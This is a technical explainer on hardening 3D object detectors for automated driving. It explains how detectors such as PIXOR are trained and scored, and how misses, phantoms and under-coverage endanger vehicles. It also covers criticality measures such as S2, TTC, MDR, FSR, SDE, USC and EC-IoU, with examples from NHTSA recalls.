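# Hardening 3D Object Detectors Against Safety-Relevant Errors

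## How a 3D object detector works and how its errors become dangerous

A 3D object detector is the neural network that locates other road users for an automated vehicle. It takes in sensor readings many times a second and outputs a list of boxes, one for each car, cyclist or pedestrian it detects, each with a position, size and heading. Tracking software links the boxes from one moment to the next, and a motion planner uses them to choose the vehicle's path and speed. In a system built this way, the planner has no other information about traffic, so the vehicle steers and brakes as if any object missing from the list were not on the road.

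All detectors make errors, but many of these errors do no harm. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, compare missing a parked car 50 m away in an adjacent lane with missing a car 10 m straight ahead on a collision course. Standard metrics penalize both misses equally. Hardening a detector means changing its training, structure or post-processing so that it makes fewer errors of a chosen dangerous kind. Chih-Hong Cheng (2020) described this idea early on in *Safety-Aware Hardening of 3D Object Detection Neural Network Systems*. Researchers call the vehicle that carries the detector the ego vehicle and judge danger from its position.

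### From sensor readings to boxes

Most detectors use lidar, cameras or both. A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of points, typically around 100,000 per full turn of the sensor. Each point's position is accurate to a few centimetres, but the points thin out with distance, and a slim object may return hardly any. A camera records colour and edges in fine detail but does not measure distance directly. In *nuScenes*, Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) found that a lidar detector of the time misplaced objects by 52 cm on average, compared with 74 cm for a camera detector. The camera detector was far better at detecting bicycles, partly because thin frames reflect few laser pulses and partly because its training favoured rare classes.

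Whatever sensor it uses, a 3D object detector describes each object it detects by a box with seven numbers: three for the position of its centre (x, y and z), three for its width, length and height, and one for yaw, its rotation about the vertical axis. Human annotators draw boxes of the same form around the objects in the training data. These boxes are the ground truth, and the network is trained to reproduce them.

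*PIXOR* (Yang, Luo and Urtasun, 2019) describes a lidar detector for cars that is simple enough to explain in full. The detector is no longer current, but Cheng's proposal builds on it. It represents the scene from above, in bird's-eye view (BEV), where road users do not overlap and a metre has the same length everywhere. It divides an area reaching 70 m ahead and 40 m to each side into 0.1 m squares. For each square, it records which of 35 height slices contain lidar points and how strongly the points reflect. The result resembles an image of 800 by 700 pixels with several dozen colour channels, so a standard image-processing network can take it as input.

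That network has two parts. The backbone, a deep stack of convolutional layers, condenses the grid into features, which are numbers that summarise the patterns around each place. The output head, a few more layers, turns these features into predictions on a coarser grid of 200 by 175 cells, each 0.4 m square. It predicts seven values for each cell. One is the probability that a car is present. The other six are the two-value offset from the cell to the car's centre, the logarithms of the car's width and length, and the cosine and sine of its heading. The network doesn't predict height or vertical position, because Yang and his co-authors assumed that cars stand on the ground.

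Training adjusts the network's weights so as to shrink a single number, the loss. In PIXOR the loss is the sum of two terms:

- The classification term covers every cell and penalises wrong probabilities. Since most cells contain only background, PIXOR uses a focal loss, which plays down the cells that the network already gets right.
- The box term covers only cells inside a car and compares the six geometry values with the ground truth. It grows with the square of small deviations and in a straight line for large ones.

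Neither loss term depends on how dangerous a mistake would be. A wrong probability for an object 60 m away adds as much to the loss as the same wrong probability at 6 m. The box term is also symmetrical, so a box placed 0.4 m too far away adds as much as one placed 0.4 m too near.

Once trained, the network produces 35,000 candidate boxes for each scan, which are then reduced in two post-processing steps. First, a confidence threshold discards every box whose probability is too low. Many duplicates remain, because a typical car covers about 45 output cells and each cell can produce a slightly different box. Non-maximum suppression then removes the duplicates by keeping the box with the highest probability, deleting every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeating the process with the most probable remaining box. In an example from Cheng, two cells produce boxes for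 the same vehicle with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8. Suppression deletes the 0.8 box even if it fits the vehicle better, because there is no ground truth to check against on the road. Suppression also runs outside the network, so standard training doesn't correct for the boxes it deletes.

Newer detectors use different components. Among those benchmarked in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), CenterPoint finds objects as peaks on a bird's-eye map of likely centres, and BEVFusion merges camera and lidar features on a shared bird's-eye map. PETR uses only camera images, with a Transformer that decodes boxes from a sparse set of queries. All of them still output boxes, and the usual training still rewards agreement with the annotated box regardless of where the object is.

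### How benchmarks score the boxes

Scoring a detector needs a rule for when a box counts as having found an object. The classic rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a car is 4 m long and 2 m wide, and the detector reports a box of the right size and heading but shifted 0.4 m along the car's length. Each box covers 8 m² and they overlap by 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 m², so together they cover 8 + 8 − 7.2 = 8.8 m², and the IoU is 7.2 / 8.8, or about 0.82.

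The KITTI dataset, recorded in Karlsruhe and released in 2012, has some 200,000 annotated boxes in the forward view. A detection must overlap an annotated box with an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars and 0.5 for pedestrians and bicycles to count as correct. The nuScenes dataset, released in 2019, has 1.4 million boxes all around the vehicle, from 1,000 twenty-second scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. It matches detections to annotated boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground instead of by overlap. Caesar and colleagues chose this rule because a pedestrian takes up so little ground that a small error in position can reduce the IoU to zero.

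A false negative, or miss, is a real object with no matching box, and a false positive, or phantom, is a box with no matching object. Lowering the confidence threshold finds more real objects (higher recall) but usually lets in more phantoms (lower precision). Average precision summarises this trade-off over all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve, and mean average precision (mAP) averages it over the object classes. nuScenes also averages over four matching distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m), and the shifted car above counts as a match at all four.

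Half of the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) comes from mAP. The other half measures how accurately the detector estimates each matched box's position, size, heading, velocity and attributes, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. Caesar and colleagues compared a lidar detector and a camera detector with almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%. The lidar detector had an NDS of 45.3% and the camera detector 38.4%, mainly because the camera detector was worse at estimating position and velocity.

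Averages of this kind can hide large differences in performance, even before we consider which errors are dangerous. PIXOR's average precision on KITTI was 75.7% over the full 70 m, but 87.7% within 30 m and 21.6% between 50 and 70 m. Yang and colleagues also noted that the detector generally fails on objects that return no lidar points, however close they are.

### Three errors and what the planner does with them

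**A missed object** causes the planner to treat occupied road as free. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, injected errors into the detector's output in a driving simulator to test two simple controllers, one for emergency braking and one for cruise control. The highway runs had no collisions without injected errors, but when the vehicle ahead vanished from the output for more than 0.4 s, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Braking began 0.6 s late on average, and at 100 km/h a car covers about 17 m in that time. Part of the problem was the controller, which treated the reappearing vehicle as a new one and restarted its hazard estimate. These collision rates apply to these rule-based controllers and don't measure how often a real detector fails in this way.

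Real detectors do lose vehicles for longer than that. On recorded drives from Argoverse 2, another driving dataset, Kaul and colleagues found a vehicle in the ego vehicle's lane that BEVFusion failed to match for about 16 s. They calculated that avoiding the vehicle would have taken braking of up to 2.4 m/s², far below the 10 m/s² they use as the limit for emergency braking. But a planner relying on BEVFusion would have had no reason to brake.

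**A phantom** causes needless braking. In the simulations of Ganiuly and colleagues, phantoms set off emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs, and in most of these cases the phantom lasted less than 0.3 s. None of the runs ended in a collision, but the sudden braking shortened the gap between vehicles and raised the risk of a rear-end crash. Requiring an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before emergency braking removed 63.7% of the false alarms, so some of these errors can be handled outside the detector. This rule would not have helped with a phantom that Kaul and colleagues found in nuScenes, which stayed 20 to 25 m ahead of the vehicle for 19 s. They estimate that responding to it would have slowed the vehicle by 26 km/h in total.

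Needless braking is a known problem on the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the US road-safety regulator's closing summary of an investigation into 695,000 Teslas, lists more than 25,000 incidents of unexpected braking and no crashes. It does not establish whether phantom detections caused the braking. How much phantoms matter also depends on who is responsible for driving. Cheng treats them as a performance issue in automated driving, where the system must not miss anything nearby. In driver assistance, he considers them more serious than misses, because an attentive driver can make up for a miss but can do little about a sudden stop with another car close behind.

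**Under-coverage** is harder to notice because the detector has found the object and the benchmark usually counts a success. The predicted box leaves out part of the object's ego-facing side or places that side too far away. Planners commonly allow for some inaccuracy with a fixed buffer around each box. Cheng points out that if the real object extends beyond its box by more than the buffer, the planner can steer into it while calculating that the path is clear. In the simulations, overestimating the distance to obstacles by 20% delayed braking by 0.5 s on average. Underestimating distance made emergency braking more frequent and traffic slower, which is a much milder problem.

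A March 2023 collision in San Francisco shows what such a delay can do. According to a recall document filed with NHTSA, a driverless Cruise car was following an articulated bus whose rear section hid the front one. The software based its estimate of the bus's motion on the predicted movement of the hidden front section. It therefore calculated that the bus was still moving forward, and the car braked too late to avoid hitting it. The case is only an analogy, because the software mispredicted the bus's motion rather than misplacing its box. In both cases, though, the software detects the obstacle but overestimates the room in front of it.

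### Two boxes with the same score

Suppose the car in the IoU calculation is directly ahead of the ego vehicle and facing the same way. One detector places its box 0.4 m too near and another 0.4 m too far. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.82 and a centre error of 0.4 m, and both count as correct in KITTI and in nuScenes. The near box makes the ego vehicle stop a little early, but the far box leaves the rear 0.4 m of the car in space that the planner treats as empty, so only the buffer prevents contact. The problem is worse for long vehicles, because a box for a 12 m bus can be 2 m too far away and still have an IoU of 10/14, or 0.71, which would clear KITTI's threshold for cars.

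Liao and colleagues illustrate the same asymmetry with two boxes around a truck. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *EC-IoU*, use a whole street scene in which every box has an IoU of about 0.7 but only some cover the side that the ego vehicle could hit. These illustrations show only that such cases are possible. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, tested how much the problem matters in recorded traffic. They enlarged the ego vehicle's outline by 80%, so that close passes would count as collisions, and checked for overlaps with other road users, first using the objects' true shapes and then a detector's boxes. The boxes' mean IoU was 0.903 where both checks found a collision and 0.904 where only one did, so IoU was practically no help in telling these cases apart.

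That finding concerns IoU on objects already close to the vehicle, and average accuracy can still affect safety. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) improved the accuracy of three detectors by adapting them to the vehicle, then passed their boxes to two planners in simulated drives where each decision changed what came next. PDM-Closed did better with all three improved detectors, mainly because it had fewer collisions. Diffusion Planner did better with only two of them, and even when given the ground-truth objects it succeeded in 56.8% of the test events, against 89.7% for PDM-Closed. Better detection can prevent collisions, but the size of the benefit depends on the planner, and a rise in mAP does not show whether the dangerous errors were among those removed.

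Hardening targets those errors in five steps. Engineers first specify which errors count as hazardous, for instance by setting stricter requirements for a critical area near the ego vehicle. They then measure those errors with scores that depend on the ego vehicle's position, such as EC-IoU and USC, which both reward covering the near side of an object. Next they change the training, often by fine-tuning an already trained network with a different loss. Post-processing may need to change as well, since non-maximum suppression can delete the box that covered the object best. Finally, they test whether the hazardous errors have become rarer and whether the vehicle has fewer collisions, which is harder to establish.

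## Deciding which errors count as hazardous

A team hardening a detector needs a written rule for which errors count as hazardous. The rule determines which objects get extra attention in training and which misses count against the detector in testing, so a poor rule undermines both. The simplest proposed rule counts errors as hazardous if they fall within a defined area around the ego vehicle. Other proposals score each object for danger or calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake.

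### A fixed area in front of the vehicle

Cheng offers a sample specification with three clauses:

- S1 marks out the critical area, a rectangle of bird's-eye grid cells that starts at the ego vehicle, runs forward and extends equally far to the left and right.
- S2 requires the detector to detect every object in that area. A box counts as a detection only if it deviates from the ground truth by no more than a fixed tolerance.
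- S3 requires reasonable performance everywhere else, with no hard limits.

The tolerance in S2 reflects the fixed buffer that the planner keeps around each box, so S2 covers under-coverage as well as misses.

In Cheng's experiment with PIXOR, the critical area reaches 30 m ahead and 15 m to each side, which covers 75 by 75 output cells, or about 16% of the full grid. Cheng writes that the area should depend on factors such as the vehicle's maximum braking and its planner's abilities, but he does not derive the 30 m from them. The smaller grid let him train on a single graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

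A fixed area is appealing because it requires only positions, which every annotated dataset contains. Engineers don't have to estimate speeds or predict what a pedestrian will do next. Two engineers with the same data will arrive at the same list of errors, and an assessor can check S2 by counting.

Its weakness is that danger depends on speed and the rectangle does not. A braking formula from Kaul and colleagues shows how much this matters. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary object at speed v from a distance R. During a reaction time t it covers v·t without slowing, which leaves R − v·t for the stop. The constant braking it then needs is

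a = v² / (2(R − v·t))

Kaul and colleagues set t to 0.3 s, the delay between sensor and brakes in an automated vehicle. At 15 m/s (54 km/h) and 30 m, the formula gives 225 / 51, or about 4.4 m/s². At 60 m it gives about 2.0 m/s². On their scale, values below 2 m/s² are safe and values of 4 m/s² or more are critical, so doubling the distance takes the object from critical to just above the safe range. These figures slightly understate the required deceleration because R is measured to the object's centre. Measuring to the rear bumper of a 4.5 m car instead raises the value at 30 m from 4.4 to 4.8 m/s².

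By the same formula, a vehicle braking at 4 m/s² can stop within 30 m only from speeds up to about 14.3 m/s (52 km/h). Above that speed, a stationary car can be outside the 30 m critical area and already require critical braking. Even at 10 m/s², the limit for emergency braking, 30 m is enough only up to about 78 km/h. At 100 km/h and 4 m/s², the vehicle needs about 105 m. The critical area therefore has to grow with speed, and somewhat more than proportionally, because braking distance depends on the square of the speed.

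Existing data and detectors limit how far S2 can extend. nuScenes scores cars only up to 50 m away, which is enough to stop from about 68 km/h when braking at 4 m/s². PIXOR's 70 m grid is enough to stop from about 81 km/h at the same deceleration. Both ranges are too short to demonstrate a motorway version of S2.

Lengthening the rectangle doesn't help with traffic from the side. A car crossing at 50 km/h covers the 15 m between the edge of Cheng's area and the ego vehicle's path in about 1.1 s. Widening the area to include it would also add parked cars, pavements and whole side streets. The alternative is to account for each object's motion.

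### A danger score for each object

Time-to-collision (TTC) is the classic measure for deciding which errors are hazardous. It divides the distance to an object by the speed at which the gap is closing, which gives the time until impact if neither party changes speed or direction. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) traces it to work by Hayward in 1972. A common threshold is around 2 s, which has some support from human behaviour. In a crossing situation described in *Pedestrian Behavior Prediction for Automated Driving* (2020), the driver brakes to keep TTC above roughly 2 s while the pedestrian is in the vehicle's path.

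A fixed TTC threshold still corresponds to harder braking at higher speeds. For a stationary object, R equals v times the TTC, so the braking formula becomes a = v / (2(TTC − t)). At a TTC of 2 s, a vehicle doing 5 m/s in a car park needs braking of 1.5 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice. At 15 m/s it needs 4.4 m/s². At 30 m/s, on a motorway, it needs 8.8 m/s², which is close to the physical limit, so a 2 s threshold is too late there.

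The assumption of constant motion causes a different problem. If the ego vehicle follows another car at exactly the same speed, the gap never closes, so the TTC is infinite however short the gap is. A detector could miss that car continuously, and none of the misses would count as hazardous under this rule until the car braked.

Reachability analysis drops the assumption. Instead of one predicted path, it works with a reachable set, which contains every state that a road user could get to within a given time under assumed limits on its motion. Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024), in *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, define the reachability-based time-to-collision as the earliest time τ at which the ego vehicle's set and the pedestrian's set overlap:

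TTC_RSB = min{ τ : R_AV(τ) ∩ R_ped(τ) ≠ ∅ }

This is the first moment a collision could happen, whether or not one is likely. The pedestrians may accelerate, and a map confines the ego vehicle's set to its driving corridor.

Lyssenko and colleagues model the ego vehicle with constant velocity, so at low speed its reachable set is tiny, and their definition can rate a pedestrian standing right beside it as uncritical. To correct this, they combine the collision score with a distance score. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the final criticality, which they use to weight errors in training, is two-thirds collision score and one-third distance score. This only partly fixes the problem, because a pedestrian whose collision score is 0 can never get a criticality above 1/3, even when almost touching the vehicle.

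Reachable sets can also overstate the hazard. Kaul and colleagues tracked the reachability-based TTC for the car that BEVFusion failed to match for 16 s. After both vehicles had stopped and the braking demand had dropped to zero, the TTC was still 1 to 2 s, because the sets include every motion the vehicles might make, including both starting to move again.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, go back to constant velocity but use more than the time. Their object criticality model takes three numbers for each object: its present distance, the closest distance at which it will pass the ego vehicle, and the time until it gets there. Each number x becomes a score of 1 − x²/Z², with a minimum of 0, where Z is a limit that the engineer chooses. The scores κ_d, κ_r and κ_t for distance, passing distance and time then combine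 into

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

One high score is enough for a high total, so the pedestrian beside the slow vehicle would get nearly 1 here. In one nuScenes scene, Ceccarelli and Montecchi set the limits to 30 m, 20 m and 8 s and scored the cars that a camera detector had missed. A car very close to the ego vehicle got 0.98, another close car in a less dangerous position got 0.89, and one within 30 m but heading elsewhere got 0.60. More distant cars on harmless courses got 0.

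The formula is better at discarding irrelevant objects than at ranking relevant ones. For example, a car that is 15 m away and due to pass at a distance of 10 m in 4 s is halfway to every limit. Each of its scores is 0.75, and its total is 0.98, the same as for the missed car right next to the ego vehicle.

Ceccarelli and Montecchi also used the scores to re-rank nine detectors on nuScenes cars. They weighted each object in recall and precision by its criticality, so missing a dangerous car lowers recall more than missing a harmless one. They tried 1,500 combinations of the three limits. The ranking differed from the usual one in 567 combinations when a box had to lie within 0.5 m of the object to match, and in 1,425 when the matching distance was 4 m.

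The swaps in those counts occur only between detectors whose ordinary average precision differs by about 0.01 or less. In one case, the detector that leads 0.722 to 0.717 on ordinary average precision falls behind, 0.7895 to 0.7903. The limits can therefore decide which of two similar detectors ranks higher. Ceccarelli and Montecchi want the application's requirements to determine these limits, and a team would do well to set them before seeing any results.

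### The effort of avoiding a collision

A score of 0.89 has no physical meaning, so an engineer can't compare it with a braking system's limits. Kaul and colleagues prefer quantities that can be compared with what a vehicle is able to do. They also use separate quantities for misses and phantoms, because a short time to collision means danger if the detector has missed the object, but only needless braking if the object isn't there.

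The Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) of a miss is the hardest the ego vehicle would have to brake if it began to react in any given frame of the miss. For a stationary object, the braking formula given earlier applies. For a moving object, the closing speed replaces v, and the equations also account for the object's own acceleration. An MDR of 4 m/s² counts as critical and anything above 6 m/s² as imminent, with a cap at 10 m/s². Calculating MDR doesn't require a planner, unlike PKL, which scores errors by how far they change a planner's trajectory.

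False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average braking demand a phantom causes, multiplied by the time the phantom lasts. An FSR counts as critical from 2.5 m/s and imminent above 5 m/s. For comparison, Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, uses a criterion of about 3.5 m/s for false activations of emergency braking.

FSR is better read as an index of disruption than as the speed a vehicle would really lose, even though its unit is m/s. The recorded vehicle never responds to the phantom, so the braking demand keeps adding up, and the highest value on nuScenes was 200 m/s. The index favours long braking demands over hard ones. In one scene, a phantom that required braking at 1.46 m/s² for 12 s scored 17.5 m/s, while another that required 6.4 m/s² for 1.5 s scored 9.5 m/s.

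For a driver following close behind, the short phantom that causes hard braking is surely the worse of the two. A phantom that causes braking of 8 m/s² for 0.3 s has an FSR of 2.4 m/s, which does not count as critical. Yet in the simulations of Ganiuly and colleagues, phantoms of less than 0.3 s caused most of the false emergency braking. A criterion for phantoms should therefore include a limit on peak braking as well as FSR.

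### How much the rule changes the count

Kaul and colleagues applied these metrics to the validation drives of nuScenes and Argoverse 2. They compared three pipelines: a lidar detector feeding the AB3DMOT tracker, the lidar detector CenterPoint, and BEVFusion. A box matched an object if their centres were within 2 m, and successive errors on the same object counted as one. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the criticality thresholds. The counts for cars on nuScenes were as follows.

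| Pipeline | Missed cars | Critical misses | Phantom cars | Critical phantoms | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 3,252 | 696 | 36,239 | 4,816 | 0.70 |
| CenterPoint | 3,554 | 764 | 40,172 | 3,468 | 0.67 |
| BEVFusion | 3,865 | 919 | 3,440 | 454 | 0.60 |

BEVFusion produced about a tenth as many phantoms as the others, but it had the most critical misses. A team that looked only at phantoms would therefore choose it, even though Cheng's S2 would rule it out. The comparison is weaker evidence against BEVFusion than it seems, because Kaul and colleagues kept every box with a confidence above 0.1 in all three pipelines, and that score does not mean the same thing in each. With a lower threshold, BEVFusion might find more cars but also produce more phantoms. Its ranking on critical misses also changed with the dataset. On Argoverse 2, it had 1,827 critical missed cars, between CenterPoint's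 1,560 and AB3DMOT's 2,024.

A more serious caveat is that about 90% of the missed cars classed as "critical" on nuScenes were outside the ego vehicle's path, and their median sideways distance was more than 20 m. If that share holds for each pipeline, only about 70 to 90 of each one's critical misses involved a car in that path.

The check before scoring is why so many distant cars get through. Braking demand depends on the distance ahead but not to the side, so Kaul and colleagues first test whether the reachable sets of the two vehicles overlap within 5 s. Each set widens with the square of time, by 1 m to either side after one second and 9 m after three. Two cars driving side by side 20 m apart therefore count as a possible collision after about 3 s. Because the check uses no map, this is true even when trees or a central barrier separate them.

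Oncoming traffic inflates the braking demand further because the closing speed includes the other car's speed, which the ego vehicle's brakes can't remove. Two cars that approach each other at 36 km/h in separate lanes, 40 m apart, produce a braking demand of 5.9 m/s², just short of imminent. In one nuScenes scene, three misses reached the cap of 10 m/s². One was the car ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, and the other two were on the opposite side of the road. The ego vehicle could have steered around even the car ahead with a sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s², provided the next lane was free.

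Kaul and colleagues also tried a stricter check, which moves each vehicle's box along a single predicted path and looks for an overlap. Across all three pipelines, with trucks included, critical misses on nuScenes fell from 2,946 to 47 and critical phantoms from 12,562 to 99, even though the detectors' outputs were the same. The loose check includes cars on the far side of the road, while the strict one can overlook a collision that happens because somebody turns or brakes. A count of hazardous errors is therefore nearly meaningless without the rule used to produce it.

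Ignoring everything off the path would not be safe either. Kaul and colleagues measure sideways distance from a straight line along the ego vehicle's heading, and on a bend with a 200 m radius, a car 40 m ahead in the same lane is already 4 m off that line. They suggest a check that uses the map or the planned route. Combined with the braking formula, this would give a critical area that follows the road and lengthens with speed, while keeping most of the simplicity of Cheng's rectangle. Crossing traffic would still need a check on its motion.

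The matching rule also affects which errors count as hazardous. With a 2 m limit, an object whose predicted box is 2.1 m off counts as missed and may get a high MDR, even though a planner might have coped with the error, while a box placed 1.9 m too far away doesn't count as an error. Kaul and colleagues recommend using their metrics to find failures that deserve a closer look, not to certify a detector as safe.

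### Whether phantoms belong in the criterion

S2 applies only where there is a real object, so a detector that filled the whole critical area with boxes would satisfy it, even though the vehicle would never move. Cheng accepts this for automated driving and counts phantoms as safety-critical only in driver assistance. Ceccarelli and Montecchi describe phantoms as a threat to reliability, by which they mean uninterrupted service. They still include phantoms in the overall score because a detector could otherwise achieve high recall by raising false alarms.

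For automated driving, official investigations count against Cheng's distinction. NHTSA (2024) examined 7,632 hard-braking events in vehicles run by the robotaxi company Cruise. The events met thresholds such as a certain rate of deceleration, so the total includes justified braking. NHTSA concluded that Cruise vehicles had contributed to 10 crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise recalled the software in all 1,194 of its vehicles, but maintained that unexpected braking was very rare and much rarer than with human drivers.

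NHTSA (2025) reached a similar conclusion about Zoox, another robotaxi developer, whose vehicles had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused injuries. Zoox describes two of them, both from April 2024. In Las Vegas, a test vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcyclist accelerating to overtake hit it from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle came up quickly from behind and moved across the lane. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle. Zoox recalled the software but argued that neither problem was a safety defect, because the severity was low and such situations were unlikely.

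These cases show that needless braking by an automated vehicle can injure people, so it is hard to call it a matter of performance. They are weaker evidence about phantoms, because Zoox's software reacted to a real cyclist and a real motorcycle but misjudged the danger. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* (2024) lists three possible causes. Only one, a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead, could include a detection box with no object in it. But needless braking endangers a motorcyclist behind the vehicle whatever its cause.

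The record for driver assistance is mixed. NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla phantom braking because of a "low demonstrated hazard", but added that closing it did not mean that no defect existed. Reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025 after software updates, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). Other systems look worse. NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints about emergency braking in Honda cars by the time it stepped up that investigation in 2024, and it counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related.

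The clearest example of a phantom comes from a November 2026 recall of more than 6,000 Peterbilt and Kenworth trucks, reported in Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. The trucks' radar software can lose its settings and revert to a default position too far to the left. The truck can then brake for stationary or slow objects in the left lane because the software mistakes them for relevant vehicles. Paccar knew of eight reports and no injuries, and it estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the fault. The article also mentions an earlier investigation of false braking in Freightliner and Western Star trucks, with 24 reports of crashes and one of a death.

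The level of automation therefore seems to be the wrong criterion for deciding which errors are hazardous. Injuries have occurred at both lower and higher levels, as have thousands of braking events that hurt nobody. In the Cruise and Zoox recalls, the danger came from someone close behind, often on two wheels, and the proposed criteria barely take such people into account. FSR does not include the gap to the following vehicle. Cheng's example area covers only the road ahead, and MDR is zero for any object behind the ego vehicle, so a detector could miss a motorcyclist close behind without making a hazardous error under either rule. The object criticality model counts objects in every direction, but it scores a phantom by the phantom's own position and motion, regardless of who is following. Since nuScenes annotates traffic all around the vehicle, a team could use it to count a phantom as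 hazardous when it would trigger hard braking with another road user too close behind to stop.

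## Scoring how safely a box is placed

An engineer can count misses and phantoms but has to measure under-coverage. Overlap alone can't measure it, as the two shifted boxes with an IoU of 0.82 showed. *CornerPoint3D* (2025) makes the same criticism of average precision.

Three measures evaluate a matched box from the ego vehicle's position. Support Distance Error is measured in metres, while USC and EC-IoU are scores between 0 and 1.

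### Support Distance Error

Deng and colleagues, who worked at Waymo and Google, introduced Support Distance Error (SDE) in 2021. It uses two lines through the centre of the ego vehicle, one along its heading and one at right angles to it. An object's lateral distance is the shortest distance from its outline to the heading line, which matters for steering past it. Its longitudinal distance is the shortest distance from its outline to the other line, which matters for choosing a speed and keeping a gap. For each direction, the error is

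SDE = distance to the true outline − distance to the predicted outline

A positive value means the predicted outline extends beyond the object, and a negative value means part of the object lies outside the outline. The published score is the larger of the two absolute errors.

For the true outline, Deng and colleagues merged the lidar points from every frame in which the object appeared. Because this outline follows a real vehicle's rounded corners, SDE can capture an error that a comparison between two boxes would miss. Even the annotated boxes had a mean SDE of 5.9 cm for objects within 5 m and 13.2 cm for objects 20 to 40 m away. Boxes from PV-RCNN, a leading lidar detector at the time, had mean SDEs of 10.7 cm and 20.7 cm at those distances. Replacing its boxes with many-sided outlines from a small additional network, StarPoly, reduced the error at 20 to 40 m to 15.2 cm.

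Deng and colleagues also use a version of SDE, called SDE@t, that accounts for later positions. They move the predicted outline along the object's true path for t seconds and measure it from the ego vehicle's position at that time. An error on a distant car can therefore count heavily if the two vehicles are about to meet.

In the collision check described earlier, mean SDE was 11.4 cm when the boxes and the true shapes both produced a collision and 16.2 cm when only one of them did, while IoU hardly differed between the two cases. Some of the difference in SDE is expected, since a collision check and SDE both depend on where an object's boundary lies.

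Ignoring the sign is a drawback for hardening, because a box 30 cm too near gets the same SDE as one 30 cm too far. Deng and colleagues penalise both because a protruding box can cause sudden braking and a collision from behind. They suggest separate limits for positive and negative errors where an application needs them. PV-RCNN's errors were mostly positive, so its boxes tended to be too large.

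Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues (2025), in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World*, penalise boxes placed too far away more than boxes placed too near. Their planning-aware average precision rejects a match if the box's nearest surface is more than 0.5 m too far away, a limit that represents the planner's safety margin. A box 0.75 m too far away therefore fails, while one 0.75 m too near still matches at three of the four distance thresholds. They also exclude hidden objects and measure position error at the box's four corners instead of its centre.

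To test the measure, they added errors to the true boxes and gave the altered boxes to a planner in the nuPlan driving simulator. As they turned the boxes further from their true headings, the driving score and the planning-aware precision both fell, while ordinary mAP stayed at 100. This supports measuring corners, but it barely tests the 0.5 m rule, which concerns distance.

### USC: covering the object as seen from the ego vehicle

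In *USC* (Uncompromising Spatial Constraints), Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2024) require the predicted box to cover the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle. They check this in both the camera view and bird's-eye view.

For the camera view, they project the eight corners of each box onto an image plane and draw the smallest upright rectangle around them. A corner at sideways position x, height y and forward distance z lands at (x/z, y/z), multiplied by the focal length. The focal length affects both boxes equally, so any value will do, and the check also works for a lidar detector with no camera. A box passes if its rectangle encloses the object's rectangle. The degree of enclosure is the intersection over ground truth:

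IoGT = area(P ∩ G) / area(G)

Here P is the predicted rectangle and G is the true one. IoGT equals 1 whenever P encloses G, however large P is. IoU is lower for the same prediction if P extends beyond G.

A predicted box that is too far away can still pass the camera check if it is large enough, so its nearest point in bird's-eye view must also be no farther from the ego vehicle than the object's. The ego-facing sides of the two boxes must not cross either, because a badly rotated box can have one corner near the ego vehicle and still leave part of the object exposed.

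To grade the distance error, Liao and colleagues compare three points on each box: the nearest one, the leftmost one and the rightmost one, as seen from the ego vehicle. If d_G and d_P are the distances to a point on the true box and to its counterpart on the predicted box, the average distance ratio is

ADR = [ product over the three points of d_G / max(d_P, d_G) ]^(1/3)

Each factor is 1 if the predicted point is at least as near as the true one, and less than 1 if it is farther away. The score for the box is the product of the two grades:

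USC = IoGT × ADR

A box can score 1 without passing all the checks, because the score leaves out the test for crossing sides. For example, a slightly rotated box can score 1 even though a corner of the object sticks out in front of it. A team that needs full coverage should also report how many boxes pass all the checks.

Averaging USC over the matched boxes of each class and then over the classes gives mAUSC. Since this average contains no misses or phantoms, Liao and colleagues combine it with the nuScenes Detection Score:

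NDS-USC = (NDS + mAUSC) / 2

### EC-IoU: giving the near side more weight

EC-IoU, or ego-centric IoU, keeps the idea of overlap but gives more weight to the parts of the object nearest the ego vehicle. In their paper on the measure, Liao and colleagues assign each point (x, y) of the true box the weight

ω(x, y) = (ρ_centre / ρ(x, y))^α

where ρ is the distance from the ego vehicle and ρ_centre is that distance for the object's centre. The centre always has a weight of 1, nearer points have more and farther points have less. The exponent α controls how strong the effect is, and α = 0 gives ordinary IoU. With A for ordinary area and W for weighted area, the score is

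EC-IoU = W(P ∩ G) / (W(G) + A(P) − A(P ∩ G))

The last two terms of the denominator are the part of the predicted box that lies outside the object. They penalise a box that is too large, so EC-IoU reaches 1 only when the two boxes coincide.

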